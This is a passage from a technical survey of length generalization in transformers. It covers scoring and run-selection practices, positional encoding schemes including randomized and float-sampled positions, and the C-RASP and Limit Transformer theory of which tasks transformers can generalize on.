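Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, use next-symbol prediction for their formal languages and count a string as correct only if the answer at every step is right. The resulting score can be much lower than per-symbol accuracy. A network that gets each symbol right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, gets only about 13% of strings of length 200 completely right.

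Whole-string scoring is closer to the definition of an exact algorithm, which allows no errors. Per-symbol scoring distinguishes a network that is nearly right from one that is guessing, which matters when researchers suspect an imprecise implementation. Both scores come from the same predictions, so researchers could easily publish both.

### The best run and the typical run

The best-of-ten scores in the 2022 benchmark are also the best over several training settings. Delétang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each network and five positional encodings for the transformer, so a transformer's score is the best of 150 runs and an LSTM's is the best of 30. If each run had a 2% chance of finding a general rule, the chance that at least one run found it would be about 95% with 150 runs and about 45% with 30. Delétang and colleagues chose the maximum because it better indicates whether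 an architecture can learn the right algorithm at all. Their averages over initializations are often much lower.

| Network and task | Best run (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Parity | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LSTM, Bucket Sort | 99.3 | 79.4 |
| Tape-RNN, Binary Addition | 100.0 | 74.3 |
| Tape-RNN, Missing Duplicate | 100.0 | 66.1 |
| Transformer, Even Pairs | 96.4 | 67.7 |
| Transformer, Bucket Sort | 91.9 | 35.7 |

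Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and noticed that models with different settings could all be perfect at those lengths but differ on longer strings. They therefore tried up to 54 combinations of size and learning rate and, among those with perfect accuracy up to length 50, chose the one that did best on lengths 51 to 100. They then trained it from several initializations and averaged five runs that were perfect on the training lengths. Lengths 51 to 100 are outside the training range, but only lengths 101 to 150 provide a clean test of the chosen setting because they weren't used to select it.

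In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) go further in selecting for success. For each of 125 regular languages, they chose the setting with the highest accuracy on lengths 451 to 500, the longest range in the test. They then tried up to 1,000 initializations until five were perfect on the training lengths, and they show the best of the five in their main figure.

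This procedure makes the failures more convincing than the successes. If even the best run of the best setting fails on a language, these transformers very probably cannot learn it with this kind of training. If the best run succeeds, a typical run might still fail. Yang and colleagues also give averages over the five runs in an appendix, and these show the same division between languages. But the averages leave out every run that did not master the training lengths, and with a limit of 1,000 attempts there could be many such runs.

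Butoi and colleagues try to measure what an architecture tends to learn separately from what it can learn. For the first, they use validation strings no longer than the training strings and report the average of ten runs. For the second, they allow validation strings of up to 80 symbols and report the best of 40 runs. On parity, the simple RNN scores 71% by the first method and 100% by the second, while the transformer only goes from 56% to 60%. The RNN's gain combines the effects of longer validation strings and of taking the best run, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

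Selecting the best run matters less when the question is about one particular network. Researchers can pick the best of 150 runs and examine how that network works, as long as they do not present its mechanism as the one transformers usually learn.

### Answers available from the last symbol

State prediction can also mislead, because a network can sometimes generalize perfectly without tracking anything. On strings from $(ab)^*$, the language of ab repeated any number of times, the automaton is in one state after every a and in another after every b. A network with no memory could therefore predict the state at every length from the current symbol alone.

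Yang and colleagues block this shortcut by placing a separator before and after every symbol, so that abab becomes &a&b&a&b&, and having the model predict the state only at the separators. Their transformers also have no positional encoding, so every separator starts as the same vector and can get information about the letters only through attention. The network can still solve $(ab)^*$ by comparing counts, since the automaton is in its starting state exactly when there have been as many a's as b's.

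The separator makes some tasks much harder. To tell whether a string of a's and b's ends in b, a network normally needs only the last symbol, but at a separator it has to find the most recent letter among all the earlier ones. Yang and colleagues defend the change by arguing that state tracking should still work when the input contains symbols that don't change the state. That is reasonable for a theory of state tracking, but a transformer that fails with separators might still answer correctly without them.

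For sorting, copying and similar tasks, Huang and colleagues use a simpler control. They train a small network that sees only the current symbol and plot its accuracy beside the transformer's. If the small network does well, the current symbol alone reveals much of the answer. This control can't detect shortcuts that use the whole string, such as the parity trick in Missing Duplicate.

### What a paper needs to state

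A score is evidence of how a network solves a task only if readers can work out what a network that hadn't learned the rule would have scored. They need the exact input, including any separators or blanks, and the labels used in training. If the task is to accept or reject strings, they also need to know how the experimenters made the strings outside the language, and the separate accuracy on those closest to it. An overall score of 93% on Cycle Navigation would not mislead readers if the paper also gave the accuracy on strings with the right form but the wrong final position.

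Experimenters should also report how many runs they trained, how many of those mastered the training lengths, and how many of these stayed accurate on longer strings. They should state which lengths influenced their choice of settings and keep at least one longer range out of that choice. If they describe attention weights or internal states, they should identify the run and give its score. If every run failed, they should describe how they searched, because suitable weights may exist that training did not find, as Delétang and colleagues say of their own failures.

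## Experiments that change the positional encoding

The transformers in the 2022 benchmark failed on 13 of its 15 tasks. They may have learned rules that work only on short strings, or something may have stopped a correct rule from working on long ones. Delétang and colleagues suspected that the failures came from positional encoding values not seen in training. Researchers can test this by retraining the models with a different encoding and keeping the rest of the set-up the same.

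### How position enters the attention score

Encoding schemes differ in where they introduce position numbers into the attention score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, so they also differ in what the head receives when a string is longer than those in training.

Absolute positional encoding (APE) has one vector $p$ for each position number and adds it to the token's own vector $e$ before the first layer. Two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, then produce the query and the key. Before scaling, the first-layer score is

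$$\big(W_Q(e_i + p_i)\big) \cdot \big(W_K(e_j + p_j)\big)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One compares the two tokens, one compares the two positions, and the other two compare a token with a position. An unfamiliar position vector can therefore disturb the last three.

In learned APE, training adjusts each vector separately. If no training string reaches position 41, the vector for that position keeps its random starting values. Sinusoidal APE uses a formula instead:

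$$p_i = [\sin(\omega_1 i), \cos(\omega_1 i), \sin(\omega_2 i), \cos(\omega_2 i), \dots]$$

Each sine and cosine pair acts like a clock hand that turns by a fixed angle at every position. The fastest hands complete several turns within 40 positions, while the slowest hardly move. With vectors of 64 numbers, the size Delétang and colleagues used, about four-fifths of the hands have not completed one turn by position 40. At position 150, most of those hands point in directions that did not occur in training.

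Rotary encoding (RoPE) adds nothing to the token vectors. It treats the numbers in each query and key as points in a plane, two numbers to a point, and rotates them by an angle proportional to the position. If $R_a$ is a rotation by the angle $a$, then

$$(R_{i\theta}\, q_i) \cdot (R_{j\theta}\, k_j) = q_i \cdot (R_{(j-i)\theta}\, k_j)$$

With rotary positional encoding, position affects the attention score between two tokens only through the distance between them, so shifting the whole string by 100 positions doesn't change the scores. But longer strings contain longer distances, and at those distances the slower rotations reach angles that didn't occur in training.

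Relative encodings use the distance directly. The one in the 2022 benchmark, from a model called Transformer-XL, computes extra terms of the score from sines and cosines of the distance. The language model T5 has a simpler scheme, which looks up the distance in a table of learned numbers and adds the result to the score. The original table has 32 entries. Each distance below 16 has its own entry, longer distances share entries in ever wider groups (40 to 45 share one, for example), and all distances from 128 up share the last. A model can therefore use an untrained entry only if its training strings were too short to cover the whole table.

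ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - m\,(i-j)$$

The slope $m$ is fixed for each head. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the penalty multiplies a token's weight by $e^{-m(i-j)}$ before normalization. In the steepest head, a token 40 places back keeps about two billionths of its weight, so tokens farther away make no difference. In the gentlest head, the factor is 0.86 at 40 places and 0.14 at 500, so the penalties do go well outside the range that head was trained on.

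### Signs of trouble inside the network

Delétang and colleagues supported their suspicion with the first-layer activations on Reverse String at length 150, which differed from those at training lengths. The blanks for the answer also take up positions, so training covered positions 1 to 80, while the length-150 strings reached position 300. They do not say which positional encoding the plotted model used.

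The layer where the mismatch appears may depend on the encoding. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with the Transformer-XL encoding and found the mismatch at length 150 in the third and fourth of five layers. On the strings they plotted, accuracy fell from 100% at length 40 to 59.6% at length 150. A later mismatch makes sense because this encoding changes only the attention weights and adds nothing to the token vectors.

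These plots are at most weak evidence. Each shows only the two directions in which the length-40 activations vary most, and a network that fails for another reason could also have unusual activations.

Cycle Navigation provides better evidence. The final place on the circle depends only on how many moves of each kind the string contains, so a network can ignore their order. In the tests by Ruoss and colleagues, the best transformer without positional encoding scored 61.9% on long strings, where chance is 20%. Adding positional information, which the task doesn't need, lowered the best score to 37.6% with ALiBi and to between 23.0% and 26.3% with the other standard encodings.

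The same tests show that the benchmark scores reported for the transformer came from models with different positional encodings. Transformers with the relative encoding scored best on Even Pairs and Bucket Sort, those with ALiBi on Reverse String, and those without positional encoding on Cycle Navigation.

### Transformers without any encoding

The transformers without positional encoding in these tests also had no causal mask, so they had no information about token order. The blanks for the answer all start as the same vector and attend to the same tokens, so the network has to output the same symbol at every blank. On Reverse String, it can do no better than output whichever symbol is more common in the input.

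We can work out what that heuristic would score. In a random binary string of length $n$, the more common symbol makes up on average about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the string. Averaged over lengths 41 to 500, this is 52.8%, which is exactly what the transformer without encoding scored on Reverse String, Duplicate String and Odds First. On Bucket Sort, which has five symbols, always answering with the most common one should score about 23.6%, and the transformer scored 23.7%. Scores slightly above chance are easy to dismiss as noise, but these match a specific heuristic closely.

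A causal mask changes the situation, because later positions can then attend to more tokens than earlier ones. Researchers call a causal transformer with no positional encoding NoPE. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, show how such a model can recover position with one averaging head. Every input begins with a special start token. The head gives equal weight to all tokens so far, and the value is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. At position $i$ its output is

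$$\frac{1 + 0 + \dots + 0}{i} = \frac{1}{i}$$

The feed-forward step can convert $1/i$ into $i$. In the next layer, a query containing $(1, -i)$ and a key containing $(j, 1)$ have the dot product $j - i$, the negative of the distance. ALiBi's penalty has the same form, so NoPE can in principle represent both absolute position and distance.

Neighbouring positions become harder to tell apart as strings get longer. Their values differ by $1/(i-1) - 1/i$, which is about 0.011 at position 10 and about 0.000001 at position 1,000. Huang and colleagues point out that, as $i$ grows, separating neighbours requires larger weights, and turning $1/i$ into $i$ requires more feed-forward units. A NoPE model trained on short strings would therefore implement position only imprecisely. In their experiments, NoPE did poorly on the induction head task, where the model has to find earlier occurrences of the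 current symbol and predict what followed them. The usual solution requires each token to attend to the one directly before it.

NoPE models also contain some information about position, even though they have no positional encoding. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) cites a finding by Chi and colleagues that the variance of the activations is lower at later positions even before training.

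Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained NoPE models with those of models that had a positional encoding. The NoPE patterns were closest to those of models with T5's table and furthest from those of models with APE or rotary encoding. They took this as a sign that NoPE learns to use relative distance. The measure is lenient, though, because it compares every head in a layer of one model with every head in the same layer of the other and keeps only the closest pair. With 12 heads in each layer, two layers count as similar if just one of the 144 pairs matches.

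### The 2023 comparison and its revisions

Kazemnejad and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of encodings in causal transformers. They trained models with about 107 million weights on ten tasks, including copying, reversing, sorting, addition and parity. Most training examples had lengths up to 20, and test examples had lengths up to 40. An answer counted as correct only if all of it was right. They compared NoPE with sinusoidal APE, rotary encoding, ALiBi and T5's table, with three runs for each combination of dataset and encoding.

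All the models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths on most tasks. On longer inputs, NoPE and T5's table ranked highest, ALiBi came in the middle, and rotary encoding and APE did badly. NoPE also needs no extra computation, whereas T5's table can make a model almost twice as slow as one with APE.

The main result is an average rank, so it does not show how well the top-ranked methods did. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* calls NoPE's length generalization extremely weak, because it extends only from a length of about 20 to about 40 and is only slightly better than that of models with an encoding. Huang and colleagues add that two of the three versions of the copying task require only the right number of output tokens, not a copy of the input. NoPE did well on those two. On the third, ordinary copying, neither NoPE nor APE generalized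 to twice the training length.

Huang and colleagues also got the opposite ranking, with APE ahead of NoPE. Their APE vectors were learned, while those in the 2023 comparison were fixed sinusoids. More importantly, they made sure that every position vector appeared in training, whereas the 2023 APE models were tested on later positions that were absent from training. The 2023 comparison therefore mostly measured how much new positions hurt each scheme, which favored NoPE because it has no position vectors.

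The poor result for rotary encoding has held up better. Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models on source code, using at most 1,024 tokens of context, and measured perplexity (lower is better). On one group of files with 1,400 tokens of context, perplexity was 2.1 with NoPE, 2.3 with ALiBi and 252 with rotary encoding. They then fine-tuned the three models on the earlier tasks, whose examples are much shorter than 1,024 tokens, and found no difference between the encodings. That result is preliminary, but it would be expected if the differences come from positions the models had not seen in training.

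### Drawing positions at random

Ruoss and colleagues attacked the problem directly by replacing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with randomized positions. They kept the benchmark's training and test lengths and let the position numbers run up to 2,048. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a length $n$ at random from 1 to 40.
2. Draw $n$ different whole numbers at random from 1 to 2,048.
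3. Sort them from smallest to largest.
4. Give the first token the encoding of the smallest number, the second token that of the next, and so on.

Suppose the draw for a string of five tokens is 1310, 87, 1984, 402, 655. After sorting, the tokens have positions 87, 402, 655, 1310 and 1984. A relative encoding uses the distances between these numbers, so the first two tokens are 315 apart. All strings in a batch share one draw, and each batch gets a new one. Over many steps, training covers the whole range of position numbers, although no training string is longer than 40 symbols. Testing uses the same procedure with more numbers.

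The drawn numbers preserve the tokens' order but not their rank. Position 655 belongs to the third token in this draw but could belong to the first or the last in another. Order is still essential. When Ruoss and colleagues did not sort the numbers in an ablation, the sinusoidal version lost 15.7 points on average. On Reverse String, Duplicate String and Odds First, it fell to 52.8%, the score of the most-common-symbol heuristic.

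They used the benchmark's non-causal transformers, scoring rule and best-of-ten convention. The table gives their scores in percent. The second column shows the best result with any standard positional encoding or with no encoding. The other two columns show results for randomized positions with the Transformer-XL encoding, which did best on most tasks.

| Task | Best without randomization | Randomized relative, best run | Randomized relative, average |
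|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 96.4 (relative) | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Modular Arithmetic, no brackets | 24.2 (ALiBi) | 28.1 | 24.9 |
| Parity | 51.9 (none) | 52.2 | 51.4 |
| Cycle Navigation | 61.9 (none) | 58.8 | 45.9 |
| Stack Manipulation | 57.5 (ALiBi) | 77.9 | 71.7 |
| Reverse String | 62.3 (ALiBi) | 95.1 | 77.1 |
| Modular Arithmetic with brackets | 32.5 (ALiBi) | 34.9 | 28.8 |
| Solve Equation | 25.7 (ALiBi) | 28.1 | 25.4 |
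| Duplicate String | 52.8 (none) | 75.1 | 73.1 |
| Missing Duplicate | 56.5 (rotary) | 100.0 | 91.4 |
| Odds First | 52.8 (none) | 69.3 | 65.9 |
| Binary Addition | 54.3 (relative) | 64.5 | 62.0 |
| Binary Multiplication | 52.2 (relative) | 50.1 | 39.1 |
| Square Root | 52.4 (relative) | 53.3 | 52.4 |
| Bucket Sort | 91.9 (relative) | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The number of tasks above the 90% threshold rises from two to four, with the addition of Reverse String and Missing Duplicate. With the best randomized encoding for each task, the average gain is 12.0 points. The largest gain is 43.5 points, on Missing Duplicate.

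On Reverse String, randomization also kept the network's internal behaviour similar at different lengths. The activations at length 150 overlapped with those at length 40 in every layer. The attention weights formed an X at both lengths, as one would expect if tokens attend to their mirror images. With the standard relative encoding, the X broke down at length 150. The randomized network still got only 99.4% of symbols right at length 150. If the errors were independent, about 40% of whole strings would be correct.

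Stack Manipulation, Duplicate String, Odds First, Binary Addition and Cycle Navigation improve but are not solved. On Cycle Navigation, randomized rotary encoding reached 73.6% in its best run and 52.9% on average. Parity, both kinds of modular arithmetic, Solve Equation, Binary Multiplication and Square Root hardly change. The best parity score with any randomized encoding is 52.6%.

For arithmetic without brackets, something other than unfamiliar positions seems to limit length generalization. Ruoss and colleagues also tested geometric attention, which searches outwards from each token and so favours nearby matches. Its best run scored 43.6%, compared with 28.1% from randomized positions, but its average was only 27.2%. They explain the gain by noting that the numbers next to an operator usually matter most.

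Long strings still differ from short ones when positions are randomized. With position numbers up to 2,048, the average gap between neighbours is about 50 for 40 tokens and about 4 for 500. Small gaps do occur in training, but never hundreds of them in one string. Ruoss and colleagues also mention that, with their method, attention still becomes less concentrated as strings grow.

The upper limit of 2,048 was not critical. Accuracy on Reverse String and Missing Duplicate was about the same with limits from 1,024 to 8,192. But the experimenter still has to choose a limit before training.

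The obvious alternative to randomizing positions is to train on long strings. For Missing Duplicate, Ruoss and colleagues trained one model with randomized positions on strings of up to 40 symbols, and another with the standard relative encoding on strings of up to 500. The first trained at 168.4 steps a second and the second at 22.1, because the computation in attention grows with the square of the length. The randomized model passed 90% accuracy on the long strings about 35 times sooner. Faster steps account for a factor of less than eight, so it must also have needed only between a fifth and a quarter as many steps.

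The slower model also shows that a transformer with the standard relative encoding can solve Missing Duplicate at these lengths if it trains on them. An inability to represent a solution therefore doesn't explain why the same kind of model scored only 54.0% after training on short strings.

### Random offsets and fractional positions

Huang and colleagues used a gentler method, shifting the whole string by a random offset $o$ so that a string of length $k$ gets the positions $1+o$ to $k+o$. With an offset of 87, a string of five tokens has positions 88 to 92. Every position vector gets some training, and neighbouring tokens still have consecutive positions, which helps with any task where a token has to find the one before it. The method is also realistic, because the same problem can appear anywhere in a language model's context.

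Even with random offsets, some pairs of positions never occur together in training. If the training strings have at most 50 tokens, for example, positions 10 and 130 both appear, but never in the same string. Huang and colleagues tested such pairs in a separate experiment. They created 200 position vectors and trained the attention scores between them to follow a chosen rule within windows of 50 positions at random offsets, then tested windows of up to 150. Rules such as "attend to the token exactly $c$ places back" generalized well when the vectors had 256 dimensions, and rules that repeat at regular intervals did so with 32. Rules such as "attend to everything more than $c$ places back" or "attend at prime distances" generalized poorly. Training on every position vector is therefore not always enough, because the network must also handle pairs of vectors it has not seen together.

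Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, removed the need to choose a largest position. For each training string they draw as many real numbers between 0 and 1 as there are tokens, sort them and multiply them by 1,000. At test time they space the positions evenly over the same range:

$$p_i = 1000 \times \frac{2i-1}{2\max(n_{\text{train}}, n_{\text{test}})}$$

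For a model trained at length 40, a test string of 40 tokens gets the positions 12.5, 37.5 and so on up to 987.5. A string of 80 tokens gets 6.25, 18.75 and so on up to 993.75. Longer strings fit into the same range with closer spacing.

Shimizu and colleagues tested this on six tasks from the 2023 comparison. On copying, sinusoidal encoding with random real numbers was still about 80% accurate at twice the training length. NoPE, which did best in the 2023 comparison, was only about 20% accurate at one and a half times that length. Across the six tasks, the new method roughly matched or beat NoPE. This supports the view that explicit positions are useful once training has covered the whole range. Random whole numbers did worse than random real numbers on copying, apparently because the models needed more training steps than they were given.

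One ablation shows how much the spacing of positions matters. With rotary encoding, average accuracy on unseen lengths of the copying task was 83.7%. Drawing the training positions from a bell curve while keeping the test positions evenly spaced reduced accuracy to zero. Spacing the test positions to match the bell curve brought it back to 81.9%. Changing the scale from 1,000 to 10 or 100,000 changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The scale of the positions therefore hardly matters as long as training and testing distribute them in the same way.

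This method has no built-in maximum length, but accuracy still declines as inputs grow.

### From the new network back to the old one

The non-causal transformer fails Reverse String with every standard encoding but passes with randomized relative positions. The task, architecture and training lengths are the same, so the treatment of positions must have caused the difference. Unfamiliar position values were probably an obstacle.

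However, randomization also changes what a network can learn. With ordinary numbering, a transformer could learn something like a table for each string length. For strings of 40 symbols, the blank at position 41 copies position 40, the blank at 42 copies position 39, and so on. This heuristic works perfectly in the training range, but it fails when the numbers change with every batch, so the network has to learn a method that depends on the order of the positions. Randomized positions might have helped by ensuring that the position values in the test strings had already appeared in training, by ruling out such tables, or both.

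The original network's low score therefore has two possible explanations. The network might have learned a general rule for reversal that failed on unfamiliar position values, or it might have learned a lookup table with no entries for longer strings. The successful network cannot show which explanation is correct, because it was trained separately and has different weights. It does show that a transformer can learn a rule from short strings that works far beyond the training range.

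To learn about the earlier network, researchers have to intervene on it. Position interpolation keeps the trained weights and scales down the positions of a long input to fit the training range, so a string twice the training length has positions half a step apart. Shimizu and colleagues tried this on copying without any fine-tuning, and it did worse than random real numbers. Success would have been strong evidence that the network already had a general rule and only lacked usable positions. The failure is harder to interpret because the network never saw half steps in training.

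If models still fail on a task with randomized positions, as they do on parity, there must be at least one obstacle besides unfamiliar positions. Unfamiliar positions may also have been a problem, because removing one of two obstacles may not improve the score.

Unfamiliar positions do not always cause failure. The causal transformer that solved Duplicate String in 2022 was trained without randomization, and Delétang and colleagues suggest that it relied on relative encoding. The longest test strings required copying across a distance of 500 tokens, while an entire training example, input and output included, had at most about 120.

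## A theory of which tasks transformers should generalize on

Transformers fail at parity with every positional encoding described in the previous section, yet they can sort long strings, a task that ranks much higher in the Chomsky hierarchy. Some researchers try to explain such differences by how easily one could program each task using only the operations a transformer has.

### From RASP to a conjecture about short programs

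In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language modelled on the transformer. Some of its instructions select positions in the string and average a value over them, as an attention head does. Others compute something at each position separately, as a feed-forward network does. If a RASP program can perform a task, a transformer with suitable weights probably could too.

However, training may not find those weights, and they may not work on longer strings. RASP also lets a program do arithmetic with position numbers, for example to fetch the symbol at position $n-i+1$ when reversing a string. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues defined a dialect called RASP-L that limits such uses of position. They conjectured that transformers tend to length-generalize on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve. The conjecture requires a short program because a long enough one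 can handle almost any task up to a fixed length by listing cases.

Huang and colleagues point out that nobody had proved the conjectured connection between short programs and length generalization, and that RASP-L was defined too loosely for anyone to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. They addressed both gaps with C-RASP, a precisely defined relative of RASP that Andy Yang and David Chiang had introduced in 2024.

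### Programs that count and compare

A C-RASP program is a fixed list of operations. Each one computes a value at every position $i$ of the string, using the results of earlier operations.

| Operation | Value at position $i$ |
|---|---|
| Symbol test | Whether the symbol at $i$ is, say, an a |
| Logic | "Not" or "and" applied to yes-or-no values |
| Count | How many positions from 1 to $i$ have a "yes" |
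| Arithmetic | The sum or difference of two counts, or the constant 1 |
| Choice | One count if a yes-or-no value is "yes", another if it is "no" |
| Comparison | Whether one count is less than or equal to another |

The program accepts a string if its last yes-or-no operation gives "yes" at the last position. The program has no loops, so its list of operations is the same for strings of any length.

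These operations suit averaging heads, because dividing both counts by $i$ doesn't change which is larger. The constant 1 becomes $1/i$, which a head can get from the start token.

Yang and colleagues, in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a C-RASP program for brackets nested at most four deep. Without the depth limit, it recognizes all balanced strings of one kind of bracket. In slightly different form, it has five steps:

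1. Opens: count the opening brackets so far.
2. Closes: count the closing brackets so far.
3. Error: check whether Closes is greater than Opens.
4. Errors so far: count the positions where step 3 gave "yes".
5. Accept: check that Opens equals Closes and that there are no errors so far.

Here is the program at work on (())(), which is balanced, and on)((), which is not.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
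|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced string** | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( | ) |
| Opens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Error | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Errors so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept | no | no | no | yes | no | **yes** |
| **Unbalanced string** | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Error | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
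| Errors so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept | no | yes | no | no | no | **no** |

Both strings contain three brackets of each kind, so their final counts are the same. To tell them apart, the program has to count the positions where an earlier comparison failed, which takes two nested levels of counting.

A rule that also rejects nesting deeper than 20 gives the same answers as the program above on every string of up to 40 symbols, but its program is longer because it needs an extra comparison and the constant 20. A learner that preferred short programs would therefore choose the exact algorithm, even though both fit the training data.

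Huang and colleagues add two kinds of position test to the language. A local test depends only on how far apart two positions are and is always false beyond some fixed distance. It lets a program check whether the symbol just before a b is an a. The result of a periodic test, such as whether position $i$ is even, repeats at regular intervals. Such a test lets a program recognize even-length strings of a's.

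Parity has no C-RASP program, even with these tests. Part of the reason is that, without position tests, every comparison eventually settles on one answer as a string of 1s grows, while the correct answer keeps alternating. A periodic test can supply the alternation, but once the string also contains 0s, you can no longer tell from a position how many 1s came before it. Huang and colleagues also prove that no C-RASP program can check whether the last symbol other than e is a b. This is a simple version of flip-flop, the task of recalling the most recently written value. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program.

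### One object for every length

Proving a theorem about length generalization requires defining what it means for a transformer to follow one rule at every length. Learned absolute positional encodings make this difficult. A model for 100 symbols has 100 position vectors and one for 200 symbols has 200, but vectors of fixed size and precision can take only finitely many values. One rule for all lengths therefore corresponds to a series of ever larger transformers.

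Huang and colleagues represent the whole series with a single mathematical object, the Limit Transformer. It has no maximum input length, its vectors have a fixed size and precision, and its attention scores contain an extra term:

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j + \phi(i,j)$$

The function $\phi$ can express relations between positions that fixed-size vectors cannot. The theory requires $\phi$ to depend only on the distance between $i$ and $j$ and to be zero beyond some distance $\tau$. It also requires the position vectors to repeat every $\Delta$ positions. Under these conditions, a finite list of numbers describes the model's behaviour at every length. The Limit Transformer exists to make proofs about ordinary transformers possible, and nobody trains one.

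Any C-RASP program with local and periodic tests translates into a Limit Transformer that satisfies both conditions. A program without position tests needs neither $\phi$ nor position vectors, so it corresponds to NoPE. Whether every such Limit Transformer has a C-RASP program is an open question.

### How the wrong algorithms run out

The main theorem concerns an idealized way of choosing a transformer for each maximum length $n$:

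1. Take all transformers with room for $n$ symbols in which the effect of position depends only on distance.
2. Keep those that match the target on every string of up to $n/2$ symbols.
3. Choose one whose complexity penalty is within $1/n$ of the lowest possible.

The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes, for every head, the sum

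$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(\text{position score between } 1 \text{ and } j\right)^2$$

This last part discourages attention between distant positions. Positions more than $n/2$ apart never occur together in training, so an accidental attention score between them could cause wrong answers on longer strings without affecting the training fit.

Huang and colleagues prove that if a Limit Transformer satisfying the two conditions computes the target, then for every $n$ above some length $N_0$, any transformer chosen in this way is correct on all strings of up to $n$ symbols, twice the training length. Conversely, if the chosen transformers generalize like this and their penalties stay below a fixed limit, such a Limit Transformer must exist.

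The proof depends on showing that there are only finitely many algorithms to consider. Because the target has a Limit Transformer, for every $n$ there is a correct transformer whose penalty is below a fixed bound. The procedure always chooses a transformer with a penalty about as low or lower, so the penalties of its choices also stay bounded. This limits the matching Limit Transformers to finitely many combinations of layers, heads, precision and weights.

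The position scores need a separate argument because their number grows with length. If scores are multiples of $2^{-p}$, each nonzero one adds at least $2^{-2p}$ to the penalty, so a bounded penalty limits how many can be nonzero. The nonzero scores could still occur at ever greater distances as $n$ grows. The proof rules this out by showing that a transformer without these distant scores would fit the same training strings with a lower penalty.

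Each wrong algorithm on the finite list makes its first mistake at some length. Once the training range includes the largest of these lengths, only correct algorithms are left.

Brackets show why the list has to be finite. There is a rule for every depth limit, so although a long enough training range eliminates any one of these rules, no single training length eliminates them all. But only finitely many of them have penalties within a fixed bound.

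The proof works for any training length that keeps growing with $n$, not only half the maximum length. If no suitable Limit Transformer computes the target, the theorem doesn't rule out success at twice the training length. Huang and colleagues can prove failure for such a target only if the test strings may be much longer than the training strings.

### Why arbitrary strings cannot be copied

To show that some tasks are out of reach, Huang and colleagues divide an input of $2N$ symbols between two people. Alice sees the first half and Bob sees the second. Bob wants to compute everything that a Limit Transformer computes at his positions, including their attention to Alice's half. He needs much less information from Alice than her full list of symbols.

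At fixed precision, the keys at Alice's positions take only finitely many relevant values, and distance matters only for the last few positions before the boundary. Alice can therefore sort her positions into a fixed number of groups so that each of Bob's queries gives the same score to every position in a group. For each group, she sends the number of positions and the sum of their value vectors, which lets Bob compute the weighted average exactly. Each count is at most $N$, so it takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, and each sum takes $O(\log N)$ bits. Repeating this for each layer gives a total of $C \log_2 N$ bits, where $C$ depends on the model but not on $N$.

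Now suppose that Alice's half is an arbitrary string of 0s and 1s and the model has to copy it into Bob's half. There are $2^N$ possible strings but only

$$2^{C \log_2 N} = N^C$$

possible messages. For large $N$, two different strings must produce the same message. When the model reaches the first symbol where they differ, Bob has the same information in both cases and predicts the same symbol, so one of the copies is wrong.

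With $C = 10$, for instance, a message has enough bits for strings of up to 58 symbols, but for a string of 100 it has only about 66 bits, which is too few. A model could copy every string in a short training range and still be unable to copy longer ones.

The same argument rules out adding two long numbers, because adding zero amounts to copying. It also rules out unlimited nesting with two kinds of bracket, where the closing half has to mirror the opening half. Copying is easier if no symbol occurs twice, because the model can find the symbol it just copied in the original and output the next one. This takes only a local position test and a match between symbols.

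These limits apply to Limit Transformers with local position scores, which Huang and colleagues use to study NoPE and absolute encodings. They do not cover the causal transformer that solved Duplicate String in 2022, apparently with a relative encoding. Attending to the token exactly one input length back is not local, because that distance grows with the string.

### How far the assumptions are from real training

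In the theorem, the chosen transformer fits every string in the training range perfectly. There are more than two quadrillion binary strings of up to 50 symbols, and real training uses only a sample. The theorem also assumes that the procedure finds a transformer with nearly the lowest penalty. It doesn't model gradient descent, which might stop at a more complicated solution or find none.

Ordinary training doesn't include this penalty, but Huang and colleagues argue that it has a similar bias because position scores start out close to zero when the vectors are large and independently initialized. That makes the penalty on distant attention plausible. It is less clear why gradient descent would minimize the number of layers or the precision, since the experimenter usually fixes both in advance.

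The theory also multiplies all attention scores by the logarithm of the string's length. Suppose one token among 1,000 scores 2 points higher than the rest. In an ordinary transformer, a token with score $s$ gets attention proportional to $e^{s}$, so the top token gets about 0.7% of the total. With the scaling, attention is proportional to $1000^{s}$, and the top token gets 99.9%. The theory thus allows heads that stay sharp at every length, although in an ordinary transformer the same scores would produce an imprecise implementation on long strings.

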